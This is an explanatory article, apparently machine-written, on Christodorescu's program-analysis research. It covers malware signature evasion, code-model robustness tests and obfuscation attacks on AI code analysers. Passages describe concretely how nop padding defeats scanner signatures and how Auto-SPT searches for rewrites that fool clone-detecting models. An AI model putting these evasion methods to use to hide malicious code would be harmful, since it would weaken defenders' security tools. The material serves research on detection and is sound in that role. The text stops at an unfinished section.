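# Mihai Christodorescu on using large language models for program and code analysis

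## What did Christodorescu's malware research show before language models?

Program analysis is the study of how to determine what a program does or could do. Antivirus software uses it to judge unfamiliar files before anyone runs them, and other tools use it to find security flaws in ordinary software. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next, have recently begun to do some of this work.

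Mihai Christodorescu is a research scientist in security and privacy at Google. His Google Research staff page, *Mihai Christodorescu*, lists program analysis among his interests. He did his doctoral research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Somesh Jha, still a frequent co-author, and moved to IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in the fall of 2007, according to his student homepage, *Mihai Christodorescu*. In recent work on language models, he and his co-authors ask whether a model that handles code well relies on what the code does or on how it looks. He and Jha asked much the same question about antivirus scanners in 2003, and the scanners did very badly.

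### A program and its harmless rewrite

Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007), use a small factorial program as an example. In lightly simplified notation, the original is on the left and their rewrite on the right:

```
1  F := 1                     1  F := 1
2  if X = 1, go to 5          2  F := F × 2 − F
3  X := X − 1                 3  if X = 1, go to 7
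4  F := F × X, go to 2        4  X := X − 1
5  stop                       5  X := X × 1
                              6  F := F × X, go to 3
                              7  stop
```

When X starts at 4, the left-hand program multiplies 3, 2 and 1 to give F = 6. The paper describes this as the factorial of X, but it is really the factorial of X − 1, because line 3 subtracts before line 4 multiplies. The right-hand program also gives 6. Its line 2 doubles F and subtracts the original value, and its line 5 multiplies X by one.

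Control flow is the order in which a program's statements can execute. On the left, line 2 either ends the program or continues to line 3, and line 4 always returns to line 2. Data flow is how values move from where a variable is set to where it is used. Line 3 sets X, and line 4 uses that X to update F. In the rewrite, the same value passes through line 5 and arrives unchanged. Static analysis works out such facts from the code without running it, so it can find behavior that no test run triggered. For instance, the loop ends only when X equals 1, so a program that started at X = 0 would count down forever if integers had no lower limit.

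A rewrite like this one, which changes how code looks but not what it does (its semantics), is called a semantics-preserving transformation. Programmers often make such changes for innocent reasons, such as giving a variable a better name. Obfuscation means making them so that code is hard to understand or recognise, and deobfuscation means trying to undo them.

### Why byte patterns fail

A classic virus scanner stores the bytes of some instructions from a known virus as a signature, and flags any file that contains them. *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) illustrates this with Chernobyl, a virus that overwrites the victim's hard disk. One signature covers versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, because they differ mainly in the date the damage starts. Part of that signature, in hexadecimal, is 42 51 50 50 0F. The byte 90 is an instruction named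 nop, which does nothing. Inserting one nop after the 42 and another before the 0F changes the sequence to 42 90 51 50 50 90 0F. The virus runs exactly as before, but the signature no longer matches.

Scanner makers can fix this by letting a signature skip any number of 90s between instructions, and by 2003 most of them used flexible patterns of roughly that kind. But nop is only the simplest padding. A virus writer can also add one to a register (a small storage slot in the processor) and then subtract it again, scatter the instructions around the file and connect them with jumps, swap one register for another, or replace an instruction with a different one that has the same effect. In the slides for their conference talk, *Static Analysis of Binaries for Malicious Code Detection*, Christodorescu and Jha called this an arms race and titled the page of scanner results "Dismal State of the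 Art".

For those results they wrote a tool that rewrites executables, and tested its output against Norton AntiVirus 7.0, McAfee VirusScan 6.01 and Command Antivirus 4.61.2. They report results for four viruses, Chernobyl, z0mbie-6.b, f0sf0r0 and Hare. All three scanners caught every original and missed every rewritten version, though the rewriting was crude, just nop padding and reordering with jumps. Norton missed Chernobyl with the padding alone, which is odd if its signatures were as flexible as most in the industry. Four viruses is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain away, because Hare had peaked in 1996 and Chernobyl in 1998, and the scanners plainly had working signatures for both.

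Christodorescu and Jha's own detector, SAFE (a static analyser for executables), examines the program's structure instead of its bytes. Two commercial tools first turn the executable into control flow graphs, which show which instructions can follow which. SAFE then labels points on the graphs with abstract descriptions, such as "move a value from B to A", "irrelevant instruction" for a nop, or "irrelevant jump" for a jump that only undoes a reordering. The virus is described by a chain of the same labels, with placeholders for the registers. SAFE reports an infection if some path through the program contains the whole chain, with each placeholder standing for the same register throughout.

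The consistency requirement accounts for data flow. One fragment of Chernobyl copies a value out of register ecx and loads a new value into ecx three instructions later. A variant might use eax for both steps. The chain requires only that the two steps share a register, so it matches both versions but not code that uses two unrelated registers.

SAFE caught all four rewritten viruses. In a larger run, with ten versions of each virus including the original, it missed none, never mistook one virus for another, and raised no false alarm on four clean programs. These results are limited evidence of its accuracy. The variants all came from the researchers' own obfuscator, which did not use encryption as a disguise, and they differed in settings such as the number of nops and jumps. Four clean programs are also far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. SAFE was slow as well. Checking the roughly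 one-megabyte QuickTime player against Chernobyl alone took about 16 minutes on a 1 GHz machine, not counting time spent in the two commercial tools, and the paper described some of the running times as unacceptably large.

### From instructions to behaviour

SAFE still described a virus by its instructions, though in abstract form. A virus writer could escape detection by replacing one instruction with an equivalent sequence, unless the tool's dictionary listed that equivalence, and Christodorescu and Jha admitted that a dictionary would handle only the common cases. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, which Christodorescu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2005, shifted the focus to what instructions do.

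In a talk from about 2007, *Behavior-Based Malware Detection*, Christodorescu described this approach in terms of "malspecs", specifications of malicious behaviour that take into account what instructions mean. Variants of a virus match the same malspec because they behave the same way, even if their bytes differ. He reported a relatively low run-time overhead, which real-time protection requires. SAFE's overhead had been far higher. He also wanted some guarantee about malware that nobody had written yet, which testing on a handful of known viruses cannot provide.

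In the 2007 paper, Dalla Preda and colleagues worked out what one could prove about a detector. They began with traces, the sequences of states that a program passes through as it runs, and kept only the contents of memory, ignoring the commands. When X starts at 4, the factorial program passes through these values of (X, F): (4, 1), (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 3), (2, 6), (1, 6). The rewritten program produces the same pairs with extra repeats, because its two added lines change nothing. Without the repeats, the two lists are identical.

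In general, program P contains a disguised copy of malware M if some part of P shows all of M's behaviour:

α(αₑ(S⟦M⟧)) ⊆ α(αₑ(αᵣ(S⟦P⟧)))

S⟦M⟧ and S⟦P⟧ are the two sets of traces. The function αᵣ keeps only the chosen part of P, αₑ removes the commands and leaves the memory contents, and α discards anything the obfuscation may have changed, which in the factorial example is the repeats.

The detector's accuracy depends almost entirely on the choice of α. If α discards too little, the detector misses rewritten malware. If α discards everything, no disguise can work, but the detector reports every program as infected with every malware, as the paper points out. The paper calls a detector complete for an obfuscation if it never misses malware disguised that way, and sound if it never raises a false alarm.

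They prove that their trace-based method is both sound and complete for a broad class of "conservative" rewrites, in which the original sequence of effects survives in order with other effects mixed in. In one example, a virus's decryption loop is padded with a line that subtracts 3 from X and another that adds it back. This padding briefly changes memory, so deleting repeats would not be enough, but the original sequence is still present inside the longer one. Renaming variables changes the original sequence itself, so they handle it separately by giving all variables standard names in the order in which the program first assigns them. They also prove that the 2005 detector, which the 2005 paper had already shown to be sound, is complete for several common obfuscations.

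These claims are stronger than any test on four viruses could support, but the proofs make a large assumption, that the detector's supporting tools are perfect "oracles". One such oracle recovers the exact control flow graph of any executable. The paper acknowledges that even disassembling an executable, the step before that, can be tricky. A real detector will rely on imperfect tools, which an attacker can target.

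### The limit on every detector

Better engineering can shrink that gap but cannot close it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

No algorithm can decide whether any two programs behave the same. Suppose program A runs some program Q silently and then prints "done", while program B loops forever and prints nothing. A and B behave the same exactly when Q never finishes, so an algorithm that could compare any two programs could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out. If A does something destructive instead of printing "done", the same argument rules out a perfect malware detector. Christodorescu and Jha faced a narrower version of this limit, because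 a tool that recognised padding in general would have to decide whether a stretch of code is equivalent to no code at all.

So every detector will miss some malware, raise some false alarms, or fail to answer on some inputs. But the theorem concerns all possible programs, and a detector could still be right about almost every program that anyone meets. Christodorescu and Jha expected to remove many common kinds of padding without excessive computation. Encouraged by a 2001 proof by Boaz Barak and colleagues that general-purpose program obfuscation is impossible, they also suggested that an attacker with limited computing power would be unable to hide a virus's behaviour completely. That seems a stretch, because a proof that no single method can disguise every program doesn't rule out a disguise that works for one particular virus.

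*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) repeats an old security adage that defenders play with universal quantifiers and attackers with existential ones. An attacker needs only one disguise that gets past the defender, who has to handle all of them.

Christodorescu and 22 co-authors wrote that report, which came out of a one-day workshop at Google in June 2023. On code analysis, they start from Rice's theorem and the money companies spend on deobfuscation, and suggest that language models might narrow the attacker's advantage. They propose fine-tuning a model (training it further) on pairs of obfuscated and deobfuscated code. They had only "some indication" that models like OpenAI's GPT-4 could do limited deobfuscation. Elsewhere in the report, they call the existing analysis of what models can do with code anecdotal, and set a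 comprehensive study as a goal for the next year or two. In 2024, Christodorescu, some of the same co-authors and others then tested ten code models.

A language model is also an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to it, and at best it gives a different approximation. It may approximate what programs do or what they usually look like, and ordinary accuracy figures do not separate the two. The scanners of 2003 caught every original virus and would have scored perfectly in a test with no rewritten code. Similarly, a model might give the right output for the factorial program because its computation keeps track of X and F, or because its training data contained thousands of similar-looking loops. In May 2026, Orvalho (2026) was still asking, in *Towards Assessing and Repairing LLM-Generated Code via Model Checking*, whether models' predictions of program output rest on sound reasoning or on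 superficial pattern matching. He renames the variables, transforms the control flow and modifies the loops, much as virus writers did, and checks whether the model still gets the answer right.

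## Do code models understand control flow and data flow?

A model that relies on what code does should perform about as well after a rewrite that leaves the code's behavior unchanged. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) using code completion, where a model receives the beginning of a program and writes the rest. The ten models they tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The method and its weaknesses still matter because newer studies also compare a model's answers before and after a rewrite.

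### How the test works

The problems are in Python and come from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests. Each has a description, a correct reference solution and unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. The researchers then did the following:

1. They rewrote the reference solution in one controlled way and ran the tests to confirm that it still worked.
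2. They cut the original and the rewritten solution at the same place and threw away the endings.
3. They gave the model the description with each beginning in turn, and the model wrote an ending for both.
4. They ran the tests on the two completed programs.

One problem concerns a triangle of numbers. The program has to find the largest total along a path from top to bottom, so it works upwards and adds to each number the larger of the two below it. Call those two L and R. StarCoder, an open code model, received everything up to the first line below, and wrote the other three lines (in simplified notation):

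```
Original            Rewritten
if L > R:           if L <= R:
    add L               add L
else:               else:
    add R               add R
```

Suppose L is 3 and R is 7. In the original, 3 > 7 is false, so the program correctly adds 7. In the rewritten version, 3 <= 7 is true, so the program adds 3. It also adds 3 if L is 7 and R is 3. StarCoder wrote the same ending for both versions, so the second program finds the smallest total instead of the largest.

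To turn such cases into a score, write h for the problem description, x for the original beginning and x′ for the rewritten one. M(h, x) is the model's completion, and A is 1 if the completed program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The mutation effect for one pair is

ME = |A(h, x′, M(h, x′)) − A(h, x, M(h, x))|

For the triangle program, ME is |0 − 1| = 1. The average mutation effect is the mean of ME over all the pairs, and it is 0 for a model that the rewrite never affects.

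### Five rewrites, ten models

Two of the rewrites change variable names. One replaces them with random five-character strings, and the other shuffles the existing names among the variables, so a variable called "total" might end up holding a position in a list. The third, the if-else flip, negates a condition and swaps the two branches, as in the triangle program. The fourth swaps statements that do not affect each other.

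The fifth rewrite breaks a definition-use chain, the link between the place where a program sets a variable and the places that use that value. Say a program sets n to 47, uses it, then sets n to its last digit, 7, and uses it again. The rewrite gives n a random new name from the second assignment on. The program still works as before, but if a model keeps writing n after that point, its code will use 47 where it needs 7. Designing rewrites like these took a lot of manual work, which the researchers hope future tools will automate.

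For the flip, the cut comes right after the condition. For the other rewrites, the model must write the last quarter of the program. The ten models were StarCoder, three sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and PaLM 2's coding version, PaLM 2-S*. The table shows the number of pairs and the lowest and highest average mutation effect among the ten models.

| Rewrite | Pairs, HumanEval and MBPP | Effect | Pairs, CodeContests | Effect |
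|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | 724 | 12.3–24.6% | 1,000 | 13.2–29.1% |
| Shuffled names | 724 | 15.1–29.1% | 1,000 | 15.6–25.4% |
| Flipped if-else | 103 | 16.1–25.2% | 1,000 | 26.4–32.5% |
| Swapped statements | 624 | 4.8–13.5% | 1,000 | 5.5–13.2% |
| Broken definition-use chain | 22 | 5.0–21.9% | 277 | 18.3–34.1% |

Swapping independent statements generally did the least damage. The largest effect, 34.1%, was for the smallest Llama 2 with a broken definition-use chain.

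Larger models generally did better, most clearly with names. The effect of random names on CodeContests fell from 29.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 17.2% for the 70-billion one. But the effect of the if-else flip on the same problems barely changed, from 29.7% to 28.6%, and for Code Llama it rose from 27.0% at 7 billion parameters to 32.0% at 34 billion. Extra training on code also helped with names, but not consistently with control flow or data flow.

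### Do the drops show a lack of understanding?

Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models lack understanding of concepts such as data flow and control flow. Their numbers support something weaker.

The average mutation effect counts changes in either direction, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a drop in accuracy. The formula takes an absolute value, so a program that fails before the rewrite and passes after it counts as much as the reverse. A model could have an effect of 20% without losing any accuracy. How much this matters depends on which pairs were counted, and the paper gives two different rules. One discards only the pairs where the model failed both times. The other keeps only problems that the model could sometimes solve in their original form, which would leave little room for improvement. Both rules remove double failures, which raises the percentages.

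The 2024 study also doesn't control for ordinary variation between runs. The researchers set the temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 so that results would be deterministic. But they report averages over ten completions per problem, and they never measure how often a pass turns into a fail by chance. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), which applies the same two kinds of renaming to tools that revise code, does control for sampling variance. The closest thing to a baseline in the 2024 study is the statement swap, which suggests that almost any edit changes 5–13% of outcomes. The 22 definition-use pairs from HumanEval and MBPP are too few to support any conclusion, since a single pair accounts for at least 4.5 percentage points.

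The if-else result is harder to dismiss, because swapping operators lowered accuracy more in one direction than in the other. In StarCoder's training data, ">" appears 3.8 times as often as its opposite, "<=". Replacing ">" with "<=" lowered StarCoder's accuracy by 16.92 points, while the reverse replacement lowered it by 1.48. The pattern was the same for the other two pairs of operators, with drops of 13.21 points against 7.37 for "==" and "!=", and 5.00 against zero for "<" and ">=". Random variation should lower accuracy about equally in both directions. So StarCoder probably did write some of these endings because they were familiar from its training data, as it seems to have done with the triangle. Three pairs of operators are not many, though, and programs that originally contained ">" may differ in other ways from programs that contained "<=".

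Despite that habit, StarCoder may still have had some grasp of what "<=" means, since most completions survived the flip. Reliance on names is even more ambiguous evidence, because names in normal code carry information. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an older kind of model to find the Java function that matches a description among 999 wrong ones. When they replaced all the names with random strings, the model's score (the average of one divided by the right answer's rank) fell from 70% to 17%, even though they had retrained it on renamed code. Some of the drop must be because the task had become harder for anyone.

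### Asking for the analysis itself

Completion is an indirect test, since a model might be able to analyse a program and still complete it badly. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, had GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini write out the analysis, and compared their answers with the output of conventional tools on Java and C/C++ code. They scored each model's graph by the number of links it shared with the tool's graph, divided by the number of links that appeared in either graph.

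The models did very badly. On Java call graphs, which show which functions call which, GPT-4o mini scored 0.12 and Gemini 0.19 out of 1. On data-flow graphs, both scored below 0.01 in both languages. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the Java data-flow scores about tenfold, to 0.05, so the models probably did badly partly because they didn't know the expected format. Su and McMillan acknowledge that they used simple prompts and no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

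Their fine-tuning experiments are more directly relevant to the 2024 study. Code Llama became much better at some of these tasks after training on them, reaching 0.91 on Java call graphs and 0.54 on Java data flow. But this training did not make it better at writing, translating or summarising code, and training on those three tasks did not improve its static analysis either. If the two skills are that separate, the quality of a model's completions is poor evidence of whether it can analyse code.

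*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models, six of them reasoning models, on 12,553 questions about 180 programs. Some questions concern data dependency, where one variable's value depends on another's, and others concern control dependency, where one statement decides whether another runs. A third type combines the two. For example, a program might set y to 1 if x is 0 and to 0 otherwise, then set z to y + 1. The program never copies x into z, but information about x still reaches z.

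Reasoning models did well at deciding whether a given dependency exists, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and false dependencies) of at least 80%. They did much worse at listing everything that a variable or line depends on, with most scoring below 40%. Performance also fell with longer functions, complicated control structures and dependencies that run backwards through the code, as they do in loops.

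A security tool often needs the full list of dependencies. In a talk on the benchmark, Xie and colleagues show a short C program that reads records, each made of a type, a length and some data. The program copies the data only if the input passes several checks. One check compares the length with the size of the input but doesn't account for the two bytes taken up by the type and the length. An input of two bytes, 1 and 2, passes every check, and the program copies two bytes from beyond the end of the input. To find this flaw, an analyser has to identify every condition that controls the copy and determine that the length comes from the input. It could miss the flaw if it misses even one of these dependencies.

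### Predicting what a program will do

In most newer tests, a model has to predict the result of one run of a program, without tools. This is narrower than static analysis, which covers all possible runs, but the answers are easy to check.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both predicted 99.2% of outputs correctly. After rewrites to the code's structure, such as exchanging one kind of loop for another, GPT-5.2 fell to 76.4% and Gemini 3 Pro to 95.8%. After renaming, they scored 75.8% and 98.4%. Unlike the 2024 study, this one used a statistical test that weighs losses against gains. By that test, Gemini's small loss from renaming was not significant, which is a big change from the models of 2023.

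The rewrites can't fully explain GPT-5.2's drop in score, so its result is weaker evidence that it relies on appearances than it first seems. When the researchers left the programs and inputs alone and only added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2%. With the original prompt and new inputs, it scored 79.6%. Its score was between 75% and 80% whenever anything differed from the published benchmark, whether or not the code had changed. It may have memorised parts of the benchmark, or it may have reasoned less on some runs, since the researchers used default settings.

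Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE* (a different benchmark from the similarly named one above), also asked models about values in the middle of a run. When GPT-5 had to answer directly, it predicted the outputs of several equivalent programs all correctly for 84.6% of problems, but answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. They call this "superficial execution". But Claude 3.7 got 61.9% on intermediate values, despite only 12.1% on outputs, and it is unlikely to follow execution three times as well as GPT-5. GPT-5's score on intermediate values rose to 64.9% when it was prompted to reason step by step, so the direct-answer format probably explains much of its low score.

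Changing a programming language's rules is a more direct way to test whether a model understands code or repeats familiar patterns. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives a model formal rules and asks it to predict whether a program will run successfully or break one of them. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules swapped or disguised familiar keywords, and the study concludes that models still rely heavily on patterns from training. It tests only open-source coding models, so stronger models may do better.

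Longer runs remain difficult for stronger models too. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has an input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one, plus two questions about the values of variables during the longer run. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model they tested:

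| Question | High reasoning | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Reasoning makes a very large difference here, and the 2024 study tested no reasoning models. The benchmark also includes 30 cases from one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about that routine, and the other models got none right, so good results on contest problems may not carry over to ordinary library code.

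Chen and colleagues report answers that became wrong separately from answers that became right. In 2,397 Python comparisons across all their models, the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 15.9 percentage points. A measure that ignores direction, like the average mutation effect, would give 28.2% for the same data. They also caution that longer inputs have effects besides lengthening the run, such as producing larger numbers.

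A right answer also doesn't show how the model got it. One of their programs loops over a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. For "01" repeated 501 times, the total is 251,502. A model could compute this by following all 1,002 steps. It could also find that the first "01" adds 2, the second adds 4, the third adds 6 and so on, which makes the total 501 × 502. A model that found this shortcut from the code would understand the loop better than one that followed every step, even though it skipped the execution.

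## What happens when code is rewritten or obfuscated?

The 2024 completion study used rewrites designed by hand and applied them one at a time. Someone who wanted to disguise code would combine many rewrites and keep whatever worked best. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) automates both the design of rewrites and the search for the combinations that work best. It uses the results to attack code clone detectors, which are models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

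Clone detection helps security tools recognise altered copies of known malware or of functions with known flaws. Copies that differ only in layout or variable names are fairly easy to match. Auto-SPT targets the hard case, where two programs behave the same but share little text or structure.

### Searching for a disguise

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, takes sample Python programs and proposes kinds of rewrite, each different from those already proposed. It then writes several programs that could carry out each rewrite. Auto-SPT tries these on 1,000 sample programs, runs unit tests to check that behaviour hasn't changed, and keeps the version that best misleads the detector. Finally, a search applies the rewrites one after another. At each step it discards any program that fails its tests and continues from the few that the detector scores as least like the original.

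The language model's share of this is a one-time cost of less than $50, by the paper's estimate. The 20 new rewrites change how a program does arithmetic, stores data and calls functions. One works on only 11 of 1,000 programs and another on 840, but at least nine work on any given program.

The detector's score M(x, x′) is its estimate of how likely it is that programs x and x′ do the same thing. The paper measures distance as

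L(x, x′) = 1 − M(x, x′)

so 0 means that the detector judged the pair to be clones and 1 means that it judged them unrelated. Every rewritten program in the experiment should be a clone of its original, so a perfect detector would always score 0. The table shows the average distance after ten rounds of search. The four older rewrites rename variables, restructure conditions, convert loops and flip if-else branches.

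| Detector | Four older rewrites, earlier code | Same four, Auto-SPT's code | Same four, five versions of each | 20 new rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The search has 20 rewriting programs to choose from in both of the last two columns, so the jump between them comes from new kinds of rewrite, not a larger number. For CodeBERT, the standard deviations are close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with these averages, so nearly every program scored close to 0 or 1. The earlier rewrites therefore probably fooled CodeBERT outright on about a quarter of programs, and the new ones on about 95%.

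The paper explains the jump with a measure of diversity. For a set of rewrites T, let D(T) be the largest distance between any two programs that can be produced from the same original by applying a fixed number of rewrites from T. The diversity of T is D(T) divided by the average value of D after removing one rewrite from the set. A diversity of 1 means that removing a rewrite does not, on average, reduce D. Diversity fell quickly as the researchers added more versions of the four older rewrites, but held up as they added new kinds.

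Unit tests can't prove that two programs are equivalent, so a few of the supposed clones may behave differently on untested inputs, and the detector would be right to separate them. A few such pairs could hardly explain a rise from 0.067 to 0.929. A more serious limitation is that the search uses the detector's own scores to find the worst case. The paper cites refactoring and compiler optimisation as reasons for the work, but its results measure how the detector performs against an attacker who can query it many times, and are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary edits.

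Hooda and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on code rewritten in the four older ways, which helped only in part. Training on the earlier implementations of those rewrites improved CodeBERT mostly against the same implementations. Training on Auto-SPT's stronger versions improved it against both sets of implementations, but only slightly against the 20 new rewrites. The paper reports no results for a detector trained on the new rewrites, so its evidence doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that Auto-SPT can produce robust detectors.

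All four detectors are also small models that compare code by converting it into lists of numbers. They don't write out their reasoning or run anything, so these results don't show that a large reasoning model would fail. Some evidence suggests that a similar search works on larger models. The *LLM Resistance Benchmark*, in the documentation for the obfuscation tool pyobfus, describes a June 2026 paper called Acoda, which combined eight rewrites and reported success rates of up to 70% against seven models, including GPT-4o. That is a maximum, though, and GPT-4o is an old model.

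### Undoing the rewrites first

Another defence is to remove the disguise before giving the code to the model. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, including Christodorescu, tried this in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) with models that predict who wrote a program. Their method converts every program to a standard form, for example by turning all "for" loops into "while" loops. If a program and its disguised version end up in the same form, the model must give the same answer for both. The 2007 malware paper used the same idea by giving all variables standard names.

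The experiment used 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants who had all solved the same eight problems. The attacker had 42 rewrites, and the normaliser could handle 35 of them. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

| Version of the model | Original code | All 42 rewrites | Only the other 7 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.4% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| Trained on attacks | 76.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
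| Normalised code | 78.7% | 71.5% | 49.9% |

The comparison with training on attacks is a little unfair, because the researchers had to weaken the training attacks to finish within a month. Still, normalisation clearly worked against the rewrites it covered. It lowered performance on original code by about ten points, presumably because it erases some of the style that identifies an author.

The last column covers an attacker who knows about the normaliser and makes only changes it doesn't undo, such as imitating another author's variable names. This is a serious problem for the method, because someone has to write an undo rule for each kind of rewrite, and Auto-SPT can now generate 20 more kinds for under $50.

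For compiled Windows malware, an attacker may not need to rewrite any code. In *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (2023), which Christodorescu also co-authored, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on older files and tested them on 3,000 malicious files from 2020. One detector, based on the EMBER set of file features, caught 54.5% of the malware when allowed to flag 1% of harmless files. After the researchers appended bytes from harmless Windows files to each malicious file, it caught 2.4%. Those bytes never run, and removing them before the analysis cancelled the attack.

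Adding whole sections from harmless programs is harder to counter, because the file lists them as genuine parts. This cut one commercial antivirus engine's detection rate from 73.2% to 14.3%. The paper's own detector analyses each section separately, so new sections can't dilute the evidence from the old ones. Its detection rate barely moved, from 51.7% to 51.3%, but it misses almost half of the malware even when not under attack. It also fails on packed files, which are very common in real malware and keep the program compressed or encrypted until it runs.

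### Models that read obfuscated code

Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, found that GPT-4 correctly explained 97.4% of ordinary C, JavaScript and Python files, as judged by four students. It scored 87% on obfuscated JavaScript, but GPT-4 itself judged those explanations. Replacing names with meaningless ones hardly reduced its performance, while using a tool that moves part of the code into WebAssembly, a low-level format for web browsers, reduced it a lot.

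Writing a clean version of the code was much harder. Fang and colleagues gave the models 100 winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. GPT-4 produced a working program for 4 of them and GPT-3.5 for 8. The contest entries were much harder to decipher than the JavaScript, so the gap between 87% and 4% overstates the difference between explaining code and rewriting it.

They also tested the models on real malware. They decompiled an Android virus that steals text messages into 908 Java files, and both models correctly described the three files that contained the code for stealing them. GPT-4 also pointed out the malicious behaviour in a botnet's code, but wrongly said that some encryption functions overwrote files. These are individual cases, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

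Specialised training helps with deobfuscation. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Code Deobfuscation* (2025) fine-tuned two models that simplified code obfuscated by up to seven successive rewrites, and they outperformed both general-purpose models and compiler optimisation. In the hardest setting, the best model reduced the number of operators and operands by an average of 89.21%. But removing necessary code also makes a program shorter, and the paper acknowledges problems with preserving the code's meaning.

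Without special training, combined techniques defeated every chat model that Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, tested in early 2025. They gave eight models the assembly code of one short function, after disguising it in several ways:

- Bogus control flow adds branches that the program can never take.
- Control flow flattening breaks the code into blocks and puts them all inside one loop, which decides what to run next.
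- Instruction substitution replaces simple operations with complicated equivalents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet undid bogus control flow without help, and GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and OpenAI's o1 undid control flow flattening without help. No model undid instruction substitution without help, and none could recover the function when all three techniques were combined, even with expert hints.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes was to treat a test that always passes as one that could fail. The bogus branches depended on whether v × (v − 1) is even, which it always is, because one of two consecutive integers must be even. GPT-4o's final "deobfuscated" program kept the fake checks and had only a placeholder comment where the real calculation should have been.

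A single function is weak evidence, and all three researchers work for Promon, which sells software protection. But the security company Quarkslab had already published an analysis of the same function, which should have made the task easier if that analysis was in the models' training data.

### Looking for flaws in disguised code

A model that can't follow disguised code might miss a vulnerability, or it might become suspicious of everything. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, found mostly the second problem. Their subtitle mentions malware, but they asked models to tell 20 vulnerable C functions from 20 safe ones, before and after obfuscation by a compiler tool. Converted to counts, their results are:

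| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17, then 16 | 5, then 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15, then 16 | 8, then 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14, then 18 | 8, then 14 |

In the paper's results, obfuscation sharply increased the number of false alarms. The paper concludes that obfuscation makes models label vulnerable functions as safe, but two of the three models did this less often on obfuscated code, and GPT-4o showed almost no change.

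In a much larger study, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 565 files in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. They counted a model as successful if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it also reported wrong ones. Depending on the language, obfuscation made models miss a flaw they had previously found in 7.5–10.7% of comparisons, and find one they had previously missed in 6.4–8.1%. The net loss was under three percentage points in every language.

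Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps by removing misleading surface cues. Another possible explanation is that models report more problems when code looks strange. Every file in the study contained a vulnerability, so reporting more problems could only help a model's score. When any reported flaw counted as a success, one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on C rose from 39% to 80% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. Better understanding of the code seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

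Virtualisation hurt the models' performance the most. It replaces part of a program with instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on C fell from 29% to 5%, although o3-mini's on Solidity fell only from 89% to 76%. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the code, apparently without unit tests like Auto-SPT's. If GPT-4o accidentally removed some of the flaws, the models were right not to report them.

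The study also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, which generally found more flaws than the plain models. The paper describes the agents in its text as substantially more robust to obfuscation, but one of its highlighted findings is that obfuscation affected them almost identically. The 40 files used in this test can't resolve the contradiction, because the researchers chose them for having changed other models' results the most.

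### Agents with tools

A model that only reads code has to work out every step itself, either internally or in its written output, while an agent can write a script to decode data or run part of the program and look at the result.

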